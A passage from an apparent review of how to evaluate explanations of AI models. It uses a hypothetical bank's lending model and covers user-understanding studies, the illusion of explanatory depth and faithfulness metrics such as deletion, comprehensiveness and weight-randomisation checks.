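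Participants trained on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they guessed the model's estimate, saw it, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers scored the guess by its distance from the model's estimate, which is a form of forward simulation with prices instead of yes-or-no answers. They scored the participant's own estimate by its distance from the model's estimate and from the true price, where there was one.

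The visible two-feature model was the easiest to predict, as expected. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so people could calculate its estimates themselves. Yet those who saw it followed its estimates no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than they were, and most would have done better to copy it.

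The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the two-feature model's estimate, which was far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices, but not in a third with 1,000 people, who had estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model.

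The researchers suspected that the formulas drew attention away from the odd mix of rooms. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned half the participants that the apartment was unusual. As before, among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula corrected the model less than those who didn't. Participants who were warned corrected the model more overall, and the researchers found no significant difference between those who saw the formula and those who didn't.

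Dinu and colleagues also question whether ease of prediction carries over to other tasks. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found that people could more easily predict what a model would output when it showed few features. In Dinu and colleagues' study, however, the number of features shown made no detectable difference to whether people chose the more accurate Airbnb model.

Baer and colleagues defend simulation tests on the grounds that an explanation should at least help people predict a model's behavior. If it can't do so in a controlled test, where people have nothing else to rely on, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. Colin and colleagues similarly argue that people who have understood a model's rules should be able to apply them to new cases.

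The apartment experiments are compatible with this defence, because a requirement can be necessary without being sufficient, but they also limit it. People whose model had a hidden formula estimated ordinary prices better than people with no model, although they predicted the model less accurately than people who saw the two-feature formula. The warning about unusual apartments improved decisions without teaching anyone how the model worked. Being able to predict a model is a reasonable minimum for claiming to understand it, but some kinds of help improve decisions without meeting that minimum.

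The bank could use a simulation test to check cheaply whether loan officers learn anything about the model from its explanations. To find out whether the explanations improve lending, it would still need an application-grounded test in which officers judge past loan applications.

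## Comparing felt understanding with demonstrated understanding

To measure the gap between felt and demonstrated understanding, the hypothetical bank needs a rating and a test score from each person. Suppose 100 volunteers study the bank's explanations and then predict the lending model's decisions on 20 new applications. Before they learn their results, they rate their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model decides" from 1 to 5. The bank counts a 4 or 5 as a claim to understand, and 15 or more correct predictions as a pass.

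| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed to understand | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Made no such claim | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

### Three ways to report the gap

The simplest comparison is to subtract the share who passed from the share who claimed to understand, which gives 60% − 30% = 30 percentage points. This doesn't show whether the same people did both. If 30 volunteers had claimed to understand and 30 others had passed, the difference would be zero, even though everyone who claimed to understand had failed.

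The share who were confident but wrong is 40%. This is probably the figure the bank should worry about most, because these people are unlikely to ask for help. But it depends on two cut-offs, and would be higher if a rating of 3 counted as a claim to understand. It also includes people who usually predict the model well but did badly on this test by chance, and excludes the ten who passed but doubted themselves.

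For a table with two rows and two columns, the correlation between claiming to understand and passing is

(20 × 30 − 40 × 10) / √(60 × 40 × 30 × 70) = 200 / 2,245 = 0.09

so the ratings are almost useless for picking out the volunteers who passed. A correlation does not show how far people overrate themselves, however, and it can be low because of the test. If nearly everyone is guessing, luck determines most of the differences in scores, and no rating can predict luck.

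Luck also affects any comparison between high and low scorers. In the Dunning-Kruger effect, people with little skill overestimate their performance. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, some of this is regression to the mean, though researchers disagree about how much. A very low score usually reflects some bad luck, so the same person would tend to do better on a second test. If all the bank's volunteers gave themselves the same rating, the lowest scorers would still look overconfident and the highest too modest. The bank should therefore publish the whole table, from which readers can work out all three figures.

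### How the gap grows when explanations are inaccurate

Baer and colleagues collected both kinds of data in their experiment with 200 participants, in which a highlighted region overlapped the true one by 100, 85, 70 or 55%. Average accuracy in predicting the simulated AI's decisions was .690, .625, .544 and .525 respectively, where guessing would give .500. Afterwards, participants rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, one of them about understanding how the AI works. The researchers report the share who agreed with that statement for three of the four groups:

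| Correctness of explanations | Said they understood | Predicted at least 80% correctly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59% | 45% (23 of 51) | 14 points |
| 70% | 40% | 0% | 40 points |
| 55% | 37% | 0% | 37 points |

At 70% correctness, the accuracy of people's predictions dropped almost to the level of guessing, but two in five still said they understood. They had already learned from feedback during practice that about half of their predictions were wrong.

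In the top row, about 30 of the 51 participants (59%) said they understood and 23 (45%) predicted well, but these need not be the same people. If all 23 good predictors said they understood, only seven people were confident and wrong. If the two groups overlapped as little as possible, 28 were. The true share is therefore between 14% and 55%, and anyone could count it from the data the researchers have released. At 70% correctness, nobody reached the 80% mark, so all 20 people who said they understood were confident and wrong by that standard.

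The standard is debatable, though. The best participants in the two lowest groups scored at most 75% (15 out of 20), so one or two of them might have met the bank's pass mark. Of the 23 good predictors, 11 did not name the right rule when asked what the AI had used; nine described something else and two reported no pattern. If understanding requires both predicting well and naming the rule, only 12 of the 51 participants (24%) qualify, and the gap in the top row grows from 14 points to 35, though that standard may be too harsh.

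Averaged across the four groups, the five ratings correlated with each other at .65 to .83, but none correlated with accuracy at more than .24. The correlations with accuracy were .28 to .43 when explanations were fully correct and mostly near zero in the other groups.

Luck can explain part of the weak relationship between ratings and accuracy. If everyone had guessed, the standard deviation of the scores on a 20-question test would have been about .11. It was .125 in the group with 55% correctness, so there was little real difference in ability for the ratings to reflect. In the group with 85% correctness, the standard deviation was .179 and some people predicted well, but most of the ratings still had almost no relationship with accuracy.

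Baer and colleagues also split the group with fully correct explanations at 80% accuracy. Correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from .21 to .33 among the good predictors and from −.15 to .10 among the other 28. The researchers advise caution because the subgroups are small and splitting people by accuracy distorts its correlation with ratings. If the pattern holds, ratings would be least informative about poor predictors, the people who most need a better explanation.

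### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overrate their understanding of things unrelated to AI. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants in their study first learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener, and wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

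Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. The illusion is therefore more specific than general overconfidence, and it particularly affects the kind of knowledge needed to answer questions about an AI model.

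Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, describe four likely causes, all of which could apply to the bank's applicants:

- People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen, such as a chart of the reasons for a refusal.
- They can name a system's parts and take this for knowing how the parts work together. An applicant who can list debt, income and years in the job may not know how the model combines them.
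- They don't know what a complete explanation would contain. It is obvious whether someone can name the capital of France, but not whether someone has fully explained a lending model.
- Most people have little practice at explaining complicated things, so they rarely discover that they can't.

Respondents may also take a question about how a model works as a question about how to use it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not a lesson on radio waves. A loan officer might agree that she understands how the model works because she knows which button produces an estimate.

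### Rating people again after a test

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion among users of AI explanations. They showed people a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Coloured cells showed how far each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP. Forty participants were supervised by video call, and 107 crowdworkers took part alone. All rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers told them that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the model's inputs, and a 7 meant also understanding the effect of particular values and possible interactions between them.

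| When participants gave the rating | Crowdworkers | Supervised participants |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the estimates | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked participants to place the model's estimate for a new borrower in one of five bands, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest estimate. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers on average (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The crowdworkers averaged 2.66, which is 13% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the supervised participants averaged 2.85, which is 16% of the way.

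Participants in both groups rated their own understanding significantly lower after the researchers showed them how many of their answers matched the model's. Ratings fell for 67% of the crowdworkers and 45% of the supervised participants. Taking the test had not lowered the ratings by itself, so adding a test to a survey without showing people their results may do nothing to correct their ratings.

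Writing an explanation lowered the supervised participants' ratings but had little effect on the crowdworkers' ratings. This may be because the supervised participants tried harder. They spent about ten minutes exploring the explanations, while the crowdworkers spent about four, and they also spent longer writing. The crowdworkers were more confident in their test answers on average, although their answers were further from the model's.

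A lower second rating is not necessarily more accurate. Someone who scores three out of eight may lower their rating because the score looks like a failed exam, even though guessing would usually produce a lower score. People may also lower their ratings for reasons unrelated to what they know. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them and then rate all six again. In the second experiment, ratings fell by 0.36 points out of 7 for the device people had explained and by 0.44 for the other five. Ratings fell by 0.19 in a control group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device.

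The third experiment used a wider range of subjects, including zippers, snow and trade with China. Again, explaining one thing made people less sure of the others, and ratings in the control group fell by 0.15. People seem to conclude that they know less in general than they thought, instead of noticing a particular gap.

Chromik and colleagues had no control group that rated its understanding twice without a test in between. The crowdworkers' fall of 0.14 after writing an explanation is about what one would expect from the control groups in the later experiments. Their fall of 0.99 after seeing the results is more than five times as large, so the results probably did change their minds. The bank could check this with a control group of volunteers who copy out a neutral text between two ratings. The fall would still only measure how far people revised their opinion, so the bank would also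 need the test scores to know how wrong they had been.

### Confidence in what an explanation leaves out

One way to be confident and wrong is to read more into an explanation than it contains. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four types of explanation for a model that predicted whether someone was at high or low risk of a disease:

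- a bar chart of how important each input is to the model overall
- a map of how one person's prediction changes with two of the inputs
- a counterfactual, which describes a small change to the inputs that would alter the prediction
- the model itself, as a decision tree or an equation

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement true or false. The other statement was on a related matter that the explanation didn't cover, so the correct answer was "cannot infer". For example, the map showed how the prediction depended on body mass index and blood glucose, and the statement was that these two factors influenced the result most. Participants could not infer this from the map because it held the other five inputs constant.

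When the explanation determined the answer, 85% of people answered correctly with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. People did much worse when the explanation did not determine the answer. The best result was then 39%, with the counterfactual, compared with 33% for guessing at random among the three answers.

People who correctly answered questions about what the explanations stated were significantly more confident than those who answered wrongly, for all four explanation types. On questions about what the explanations left out, people who answered wrongly were more confident, though this difference was significant only for the bar chart and the model itself, not for the map or the counterfactual.

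The answer options may explain part of the reversal. Someone might choose "cannot infer" only because they feel unsure, and would then be correct with low confidence. The least confident participants chose it only slightly more often than average, but this compares different people, and each person could still have chosen it mainly on questions that felt difficult.

The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was accurate, so the misreadings can't have come from unfaithful explanations. People found the bar chart and the map easiest to understand, but these were significantly more open to misreading than the counterfactual. However, the study's main analysis found no significant difference between them and the model itself.

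The bank's letters carry the same risk. An applicant who reads that debt was the main reason for a refusal may conclude that paying off a credit card would reverse the decision. The letter doesn't say that, and the applicant could still get full marks on a test of what it does say. The bank should add questions to the test whose right answer is "the letter doesn't tell you", and record confidence for each question separately.

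### Choosing between two explanations

Even if ratings are a poor guide to which people understand, they could still show which explanation is better, since individual errors might cancel out in an average. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, using a simulated AI that judged from photographs whether the share of fat in a meal exceeded a given percentage. It was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four other meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

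In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, a task called forward simulation. In another, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no help. Everyone who saw explanations saw both types.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
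| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people judging meals | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to judge the meals preferred the list of ingredients, trusted it more and found it more helpful, but they were significantly better at overruling the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. Choosing the explanation by preference would therefore have left users more exposed to errors. The two types of explanation did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in how well people felt they understood the recommendations.

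The prediction task would not have helped the company either, because people predicted the AI equally well with both types of explanation. People doing that task preferred the similar meals, but the preference reversed when people had to make the decision themselves. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can ignore it and accept the recommendation. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

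Because this study compares types of explanation, it doesn't show whether the people who felt they understood best also made the best decisions. Its results are still a reason not to choose an explanation from ratings alone. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for instance, explanations written by a language model raised perceived understanding of an AI's decisions (standardised effect 0.47) and perceived trust. Those ratings don't show whether users became any better at noticing the AI's mistakes.

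### When ratings do track ability

Studies of people's general skill with AI offer a wider comparison. Many questionnaires ask people how well they understand and use AI, and a smaller number of tests score their answers. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies that had given people both:

| Participants | Correlation between self-rating and test |
|---|---|
| 120 | .21 |
| 514 | .04 |
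| 2,131 | .05 |

The combined correlation between self-ratings and test scores was .055 (95% confidence interval −.047 to .156), so self-ratings would account for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. Poor tests are unlikely to fully explain this weak correlation, because the test in the study of 514 people correlated at .58 with another test of AI knowledge.

The estimate is still fragile. All three studies come from one research programme, surveyed German-speaking adults and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. The largest provides 77% of the weight, and its published correlation and p-value are inconsistent for a sample of that size. Adding a fourth study, of 288 teachers, raised the estimate to .079, though that study compared separate parts of the questionnaire and test instead of their totals. Verí concludes that the evidence gives no reason to substitute self-ratings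 for test scores, but that it doesn't establish the correlation in the wider population. General knowledge of AI also differs from understanding one model's explanations.

Some self-reports do predict performance. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues on critical thinking when using AI, which covers checking the AI's claims, wanting to understand them and reflecting on its use. People who scored higher judged more accurately whether claims were true in a fact-checking task with a GPT-powered tool. The questionnaire may work better because it asks partly about habits, and people can more easily remember whether they usually check a source than know whether they have understood a mechanism.

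Ratings can also detect a large improvement. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw explanations with the AI's recommendations rated their understanding higher than people who saw recommendations alone (3.84 compared with 3.67 out of 5). They also judged 74% of the meals correctly, compared with 68%. A bank might therefore be able to use ratings to decide whether to explain its model at all, even if ratings would mislead it about which type of explanation to use.

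In most of the favourable cases, people can check their understanding for themselves. They can look again at a chart, recall their own habits or, as in the practice round with fully correct explanations, see that their predictions are consistently right. Loan applicants can't do this, because they see one decision and never learn what the model would have done with different figures. The bank could give volunteers ten practice applications with the answers before asking for a rating, and break the results down by whether each volunteer passed the test.

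If the ratings then agree closely with the scores, the bank could use ratings alone for routine monitoring, which would be cheaper. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the model or the letters. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, moving the highlighted region by 15% of its width removed most of the relationship between what people said they understood and what they could predict.

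## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The hypothetical bank can check whether the reasons in its refusal letter are the ones that influenced the lending model's estimate, although applicants can't. It needs no volunteers for this test, in which it changes an application, runs the model again and compares the new estimate with what the explanation implied. Researchers have turned this idea and others into metrics. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, found more than 400 metrics for explanations in 362 sources and merged them into 41. The metrics relevant here test whether feature attributions, or short lists of reasons taken from them, are faithful to the model.

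### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests for heat maps of photographs. In the deletion test, the researcher removes inputs in order of their explanation scores, highest first, and records the model's output after each removal. If the highest-scored inputs are the ones that matter, the output falls quickly and the area under the output curve is small. Removing an input means replacing it with a baseline, a value meant to carry no information, such as grey for a pixel or zero for a number.

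A model with three inputs is small enough to test by hand. Suppose its output is 4*a* + 2*b* + *c*, all three inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0. The output starts at 7. An explanation that ranks the inputs *a*, *b*, *c* gives outputs of 7, 3, 1 and 0 as they disappear. The area is the sum of the averages of neighbouring outputs:

(7 + 3)/2 + (3 + 1)/2 + (1 + 0)/2 = 7.5

If the output had stayed at 7 throughout, the area would have been 3 × 7 = 21, so the normalised area is 7.5/21 = .36. The reverse ranking gives outputs of 7, 6, 4 and 0, so its area is 13.5 and its normalised area is 13.5/21 = .64.

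Lower scores are better, but the lowest score any ranking can get on this model is .36, and the six possible rankings average .50. Readers can't tell whether .36 is good if a report gives only that score.

The insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the inputs in order of importance, so a larger area is better. The ranking *a*, *b*, *c* gives outputs of 0, 4, 6 and 7 and a score of .64. For a model that adds up its inputs, the insertion score is always 1 minus the deletion score, so it adds no information. For image classifiers, the two tests can rank explanations differently. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), heat maps with a few sharp peaks tend to score well on deletion, while spread-out maps score well on insertion.

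### Selected reasons and the size of scores

A refusal letter doesn't rank every input. It names two or three. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of benchmarks for language models that highlight the words behind an answer, proposed two scores for such selections:

comprehensiveness = output for the full input − output without the selected parts

sufficiency = output for the full input − output with only the selected parts

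The output here is the probability the model gives to its original answer. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the selected words should lower that probability, and low sufficiency, because the selected words alone should nearly preserve it. In the three-input model, naming *a* gives a comprehensiveness of 7 − 3 = 4 and a sufficiency of 7 − 4 = 3. Naming *c* is worse on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 6.

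None of these scores takes any notice of how large the attributions are. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, does. The researcher changes the input in various ways and uses the attributions to predict each change in the output, multiplying every score by the change in its input and adding up the results. Infidelity is the average squared error of those predictions:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

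Another test, completeness, requires only that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. That difference is 7 here. The table shows the results of three of the tests on four explanations of the same model. For infidelity, each input is changed from 1 to 0 in turn.

| Scores for *a*, *b*, *c* | Deletion (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Adds up to 7? |
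|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | .36 | 0 | Yes |
| 40, 20, 10 | .36 | 567 | No |
| 2, 3, 1 | .45 | 1.67 | No |
| 1, 2, 4 | .64 | 6 | Yes |

The explanation in the last row ranks the inputs in exactly the wrong order and still passes the completeness test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method passes this test trivially if it is designed to produce scores with the right total.

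The two middle rows are harder to rank, because 40, 20, 10 scores better on deletion and 2, 3, 1 scores better on infidelity. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can reverse each other's rankings in this way. They argue that this isn't measurement error. An attribution can be read as a ranking, as a forecast of how far the output would move, or as a way to pick the top few inputs, and each metric checks a different reading. The bank's letters print the top reasons without numbers, so only the order matters to applicants, but an analyst who wants to know how much the estimate would change with less debt needs the attribution sizes.

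### Where deletion breaks down

With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, deleting inputs from the three-input model leaves the output at 7, so every ranking scores 1. Nobody would choose that baseline for this model, but the same problem occurs when the baseline is zero debt and an applicant has no debts. Deleting the debt input then changes nothing, so the test can't detect its importance even if having no debts is the main reason for the approval.

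Less extreme baselines change the answer too. Suppose the output is a risk score and the bank compares the applicant with an approved customer whose inputs are .75, 0 and 0. Replacing *a* now lowers the score by 1, *b* by 2 and *c* by 1, so the main reason for refusal is *b*. Shanklin and colleagues explain that US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, and that the official interpretation of the rule gives two examples of acceptable comparisons: the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or the average of all applicants. A lender's choice between these averages could change the reasons it gives an applicant.

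Petsiuk and colleagues used different baselines for their two tests. In the deletion test, they replaced regions with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. In the insertion test, they started from a blurred photograph, because a classifier may mistake an oval patch on a blank canvas for a balloon.

Deletion is also less reliable when the output depends on a combination of inputs. Suppose a model's output is 7 if *a* and *b* are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Deleting either one changes the output to 0, so they look equally important and both rankings score .25. A letter that names only *a* gets the highest possible comprehensiveness, even though the output depends just as much on *b*. Sufficiency reveals the omission, because keeping only *a* gives an output of 0.

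The results reverse if either input is enough by itself. Deleting *a* alone changes nothing, so a letter naming *a* has a comprehensiveness of 0 and perfect sufficiency. Both rankings now score .75 on deletion, so the best possible explanations score .25 on one model and .75 on the other.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found the same problem in a common version of comprehensiveness, which averages the fall in output over every deletion step. They gave two simple additive models their exactly correct attributions. The attributions scored .75 for one model and .90 for the other, only because the second model relied on fewer inputs. When real language models classified short reviews, the best score any ranking could reach averaged about .3 for one model and .8 for another. A score of .25 would therefore be excellent for the first and poor for the second. They also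 found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that had compared such scores across models.

They rescale each score between the worst and best scores that any word order could achieve on that model and input. Trying every order is feasible only for short texts, since 12 words already have 479 million orders, so for longer texts they search for good and bad orders. Rescaling often changed which model scored as more faithful. The ranking of attribution methods within a single model changed much less, with rank correlations of .81 to .99 between the raw and rescaled results. A vendor therefore can't use raw deletion scores to claim that its model has more faithful explanations than a competitor's, but the bank can use them to compare two explanation methods for its own model.

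### Inputs the model has never seen

A loan application with zero income, no postcode and twenty years in the same job is unlike anything in the training data. If the model's estimate drops sharply, the drop may be due to the missing income or to the model's erratic behaviour on unusual inputs.

This also makes the scores easy to inflate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects inputs with words removed and changes the model's output only for those inputs. On a set of medical trial reports, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from .05 to .65, while the model's performance on ordinary inputs stayed the same. Before accepting a vendor's comprehensiveness score, an auditor would need to know that the vendor hadn't trained for it.

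Remove-and-retrain, a test that Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. The researcher deletes the highest-scored inputs from every training example, trains a new model on what is left and measures how far its accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on examples with similar gaps, a fall should mean that the deleted inputs carried useful information.

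A retrained model is different from the one the bank uses. If the data contain both monthly and annual income, and the original model relied on the monthly figure, deleting that figure would hardly affect a retrained model, which could switch to the annual one. A faithful explanation would then fail the test. Retraining a large model many times also takes a lot of computation.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes that the model was trained to handle. Developers can train a model to handle such changes from the start, but a bank that has bought a finished model can't. The bank can still replace an applicant's figures with other applicants' figures rather than zeros.

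### Randomising the model's weights

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if the learning is wiped out. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared the heat maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shirt might be labelled "shoe", and trained a model to memorise them. An explanation that looks the same for this model as for one trained on the correct labels can't depend on any real link between pictures and labels.

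Plain gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as it traces influence back through the network, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The heat maps from both versions hardly changed as the network lost everything it had learned. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a model. The outlines had looked convincing because people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

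For some other methods, the results depended on how the researchers compared the explanations. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual picture. After randomisation, the bird was still visible, but so many scores had changed sign that their correlation with the original scores fell to about zero.

Later work has cast doubt on the test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that a heat map of random noise gets an almost ideal score, because one random map doesn't resemble the next. They also found that guided backpropagation, which does very badly on the randomization test, clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in a test that hid parts of the picture.

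A faithful explanation may change little when a network's last layers are randomised, because the earlier layers stay intact. If those earlier layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no later layer can, so a faithful heat map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past the randomised layer, so their outputs barely change, and a faithful explanation should barely change either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test on tasks designed to make the relevant part of the picture unambiguous.

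The test is still worth an afternoon of the bank's time. If the bank randomises the whole lending model and the letters keep citing debt and years in the job, those reasons come from the explanation software or the data, not from anything the model learned.

### How often methods and metrics disagree

Attribution methods can explain the same output differently. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trace the name for this, the "disagreement problem", to a 2022 paper by Krishna and colleagues. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) notes that such methods can disagree without any being wrong, because they calculate importance differently. In the model that needs both *a* and *b*, SHAP gives each input 3.5, while a method that deletes one input at a time gives each 7. In the model that needs only one of the two, SHAP again gives each 3.5, and the deletion method gives each 0.

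How often two explanation methods disagree depends on what counts as disagreement. If one method ranks the bank's inputs as debt, postcode, income and another ranks them as debt, income, postcode, they agree on the top input and on which inputs make up the top three. They disagree on the top two, so a letter giving two reasons would differ depending on the method used.

The metrics don't settle such disputes, because they also conflict. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, shows that deletion, insertion and remove-and-retrain rank the same methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd heat map that Poppi and colleagues built, which beat leading methods on several existing metrics.

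*DocXEval* (2026) compares metrics more broadly, using models that read scanned documents. Across all its datasets and models, five faithfulness metrics, including sufficiency and the averaged deletion score, ranked explanation methods in much the same order. Infidelity and monotonicity, which checks whether inputs with higher scores have larger effects, correlated with none of the others. The agreement among the five is mildly reassuring, but they all alter inputs and record the output, so they could share the same faults.

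### Testing the metrics against known answers

To test whether a metric is right, researchers need a case in which they already know the correct explanation. One way is to create data in which a single planted feature distinguishes the classes, train a model on it and check whether the explanation highlights that feature. Researchers usually measure the overlap, which is the number of points that the feature and the explanation share divided by the number that either one covers. If the planted feature covers 30 points of a graph and the explanation highlights 30, of which 20 are shared, the overlap is 20 out of 40, or .50.

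To know what a correct explanation should highlight, researchers have to plant the feature that the model relies on. For ordinary photographs, they often score heat maps against boxes that people have drawn around an object. But a classifier may recognise cars by the road beneath them, and a heat map that faithfully highlights the road would then score badly. Akter et al. (2026) warn in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that, in medical scans, better overlap between a heat map and a tumour doesn't establish that the model relies more on relevant evidence.

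Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, used planted features to test deletion itself. They created eight datasets of noisy graphs, each with two classes whose features differed in strength or length, and trained two types of neural network on them. They then scored three attribution methods in two ways. One score compared the damage from deleting the highest-ranked points first with the damage from deleting the lowest-ranked first. The other measured how well the attributions picked out the planted region, corrected for chance:

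(score − share of the graph that the feature covers) / (1 − share of the graph that the feature covers)

The two approaches mostly gave opposite results. Explanations were better for the class with the stronger or longer feature in seven of the eight datasets when judged by the planted region, but better for the other class in six when judged by deletion. Correlations between the two scores for individual graphs ranged from −.18 to .29, depending on the dataset and class.

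The attribution methods also differed from each other. For the stronger of two wave patterns, a method that hides parts of the graph scored .68 on one network and integrated gradients scored .26. On the other network, the two methods scored .68 and .65, so testing a method on one model does little to predict how well it will do on another.

The error may lie in the overlap score rather than in the deletion test. When the feature was a sudden jump to a higher level, the attributions seemed to pick out the moment of change, not the whole raised section. A model can classify such a graph from the jump alone, and the overlap score would then penalise a correct explanation. Baer and colleagues caution in their later user study that high accuracy on planted data doesn't guarantee that a model uses the intended feature.

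Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, removed that doubt by using decision trees, whose every step is visible. They gave the trees pictures of circles, squares and crosses. Each explanation consisted of the pixels the tree had checked, so a perfect metric should have given every explanation a perfect score.

| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
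|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | .79 | .30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | .78 | .49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | .22 | .23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

The first two metrics correlate the attributions with the changes in output when the researcher alters the corresponding pixels. Region perturbation is a form of deletion. Painting pixels black does little harm on a black background but produces unfamiliar pictures on a textured one, which probably explains the fall in the first two rows. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use.

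That verdict is too harsh on region perturbation. Edin and colleagues show that a perfect explanation usually can't reach 1 on a deletion score, so .22 might be close to the maximum for these trees. The infidelity figures are also weaker evidence against that measure than they seem. The researchers knew for certain which pixels a tree checks, but they based the size of each pixel's score on how well it had sorted the training data, while infidelity measures how well those sizes predict changes in the output.

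An easier test is to score pairs of explanations with a metric and count how often the more faithful one gets the better score. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) calls this percentage diagnosticity, and random guessing would score 50%. The less faithful explanation in each pair is typically random, so a high score doesn't show that the metric can tell two reasonable explanations apart. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) makes the test harder by editing a model so that researchers know which of two explanations is true. It mainly covers explanations written in words.

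All of these metrics have weaknesses. Deletion and comprehensiveness are the most reliable, but only for comparing explanations of one model with one baseline. Even then, the planted graphs show that an explanation may not score higher for finding the right part of the graph. The correlation metrics did reasonably well only where deleting pixels left the pictures looking normal. Infidelity is hard to defend unless the attributions are in the same units as the output.

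### What a pass and a fail justify

Defenders of these tests can accept most of the criticism and still argue that a rough metric can identify a useless explanation. Adebayo and colleagues made this argument for their own checks, writing that if an explanation stays the same under a change that ought to matter for the task, "we can safely reject the method". They did not suggest that passing the checks made a method good.

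The argument works if only bad explanations fail, and the cases above include several good ones that would. A fail therefore justifies rejection only after the researcher has excluded the innocent causes:

| Test | What a pass justifies | What to exclude before rejecting a fail |
|---|---|---|
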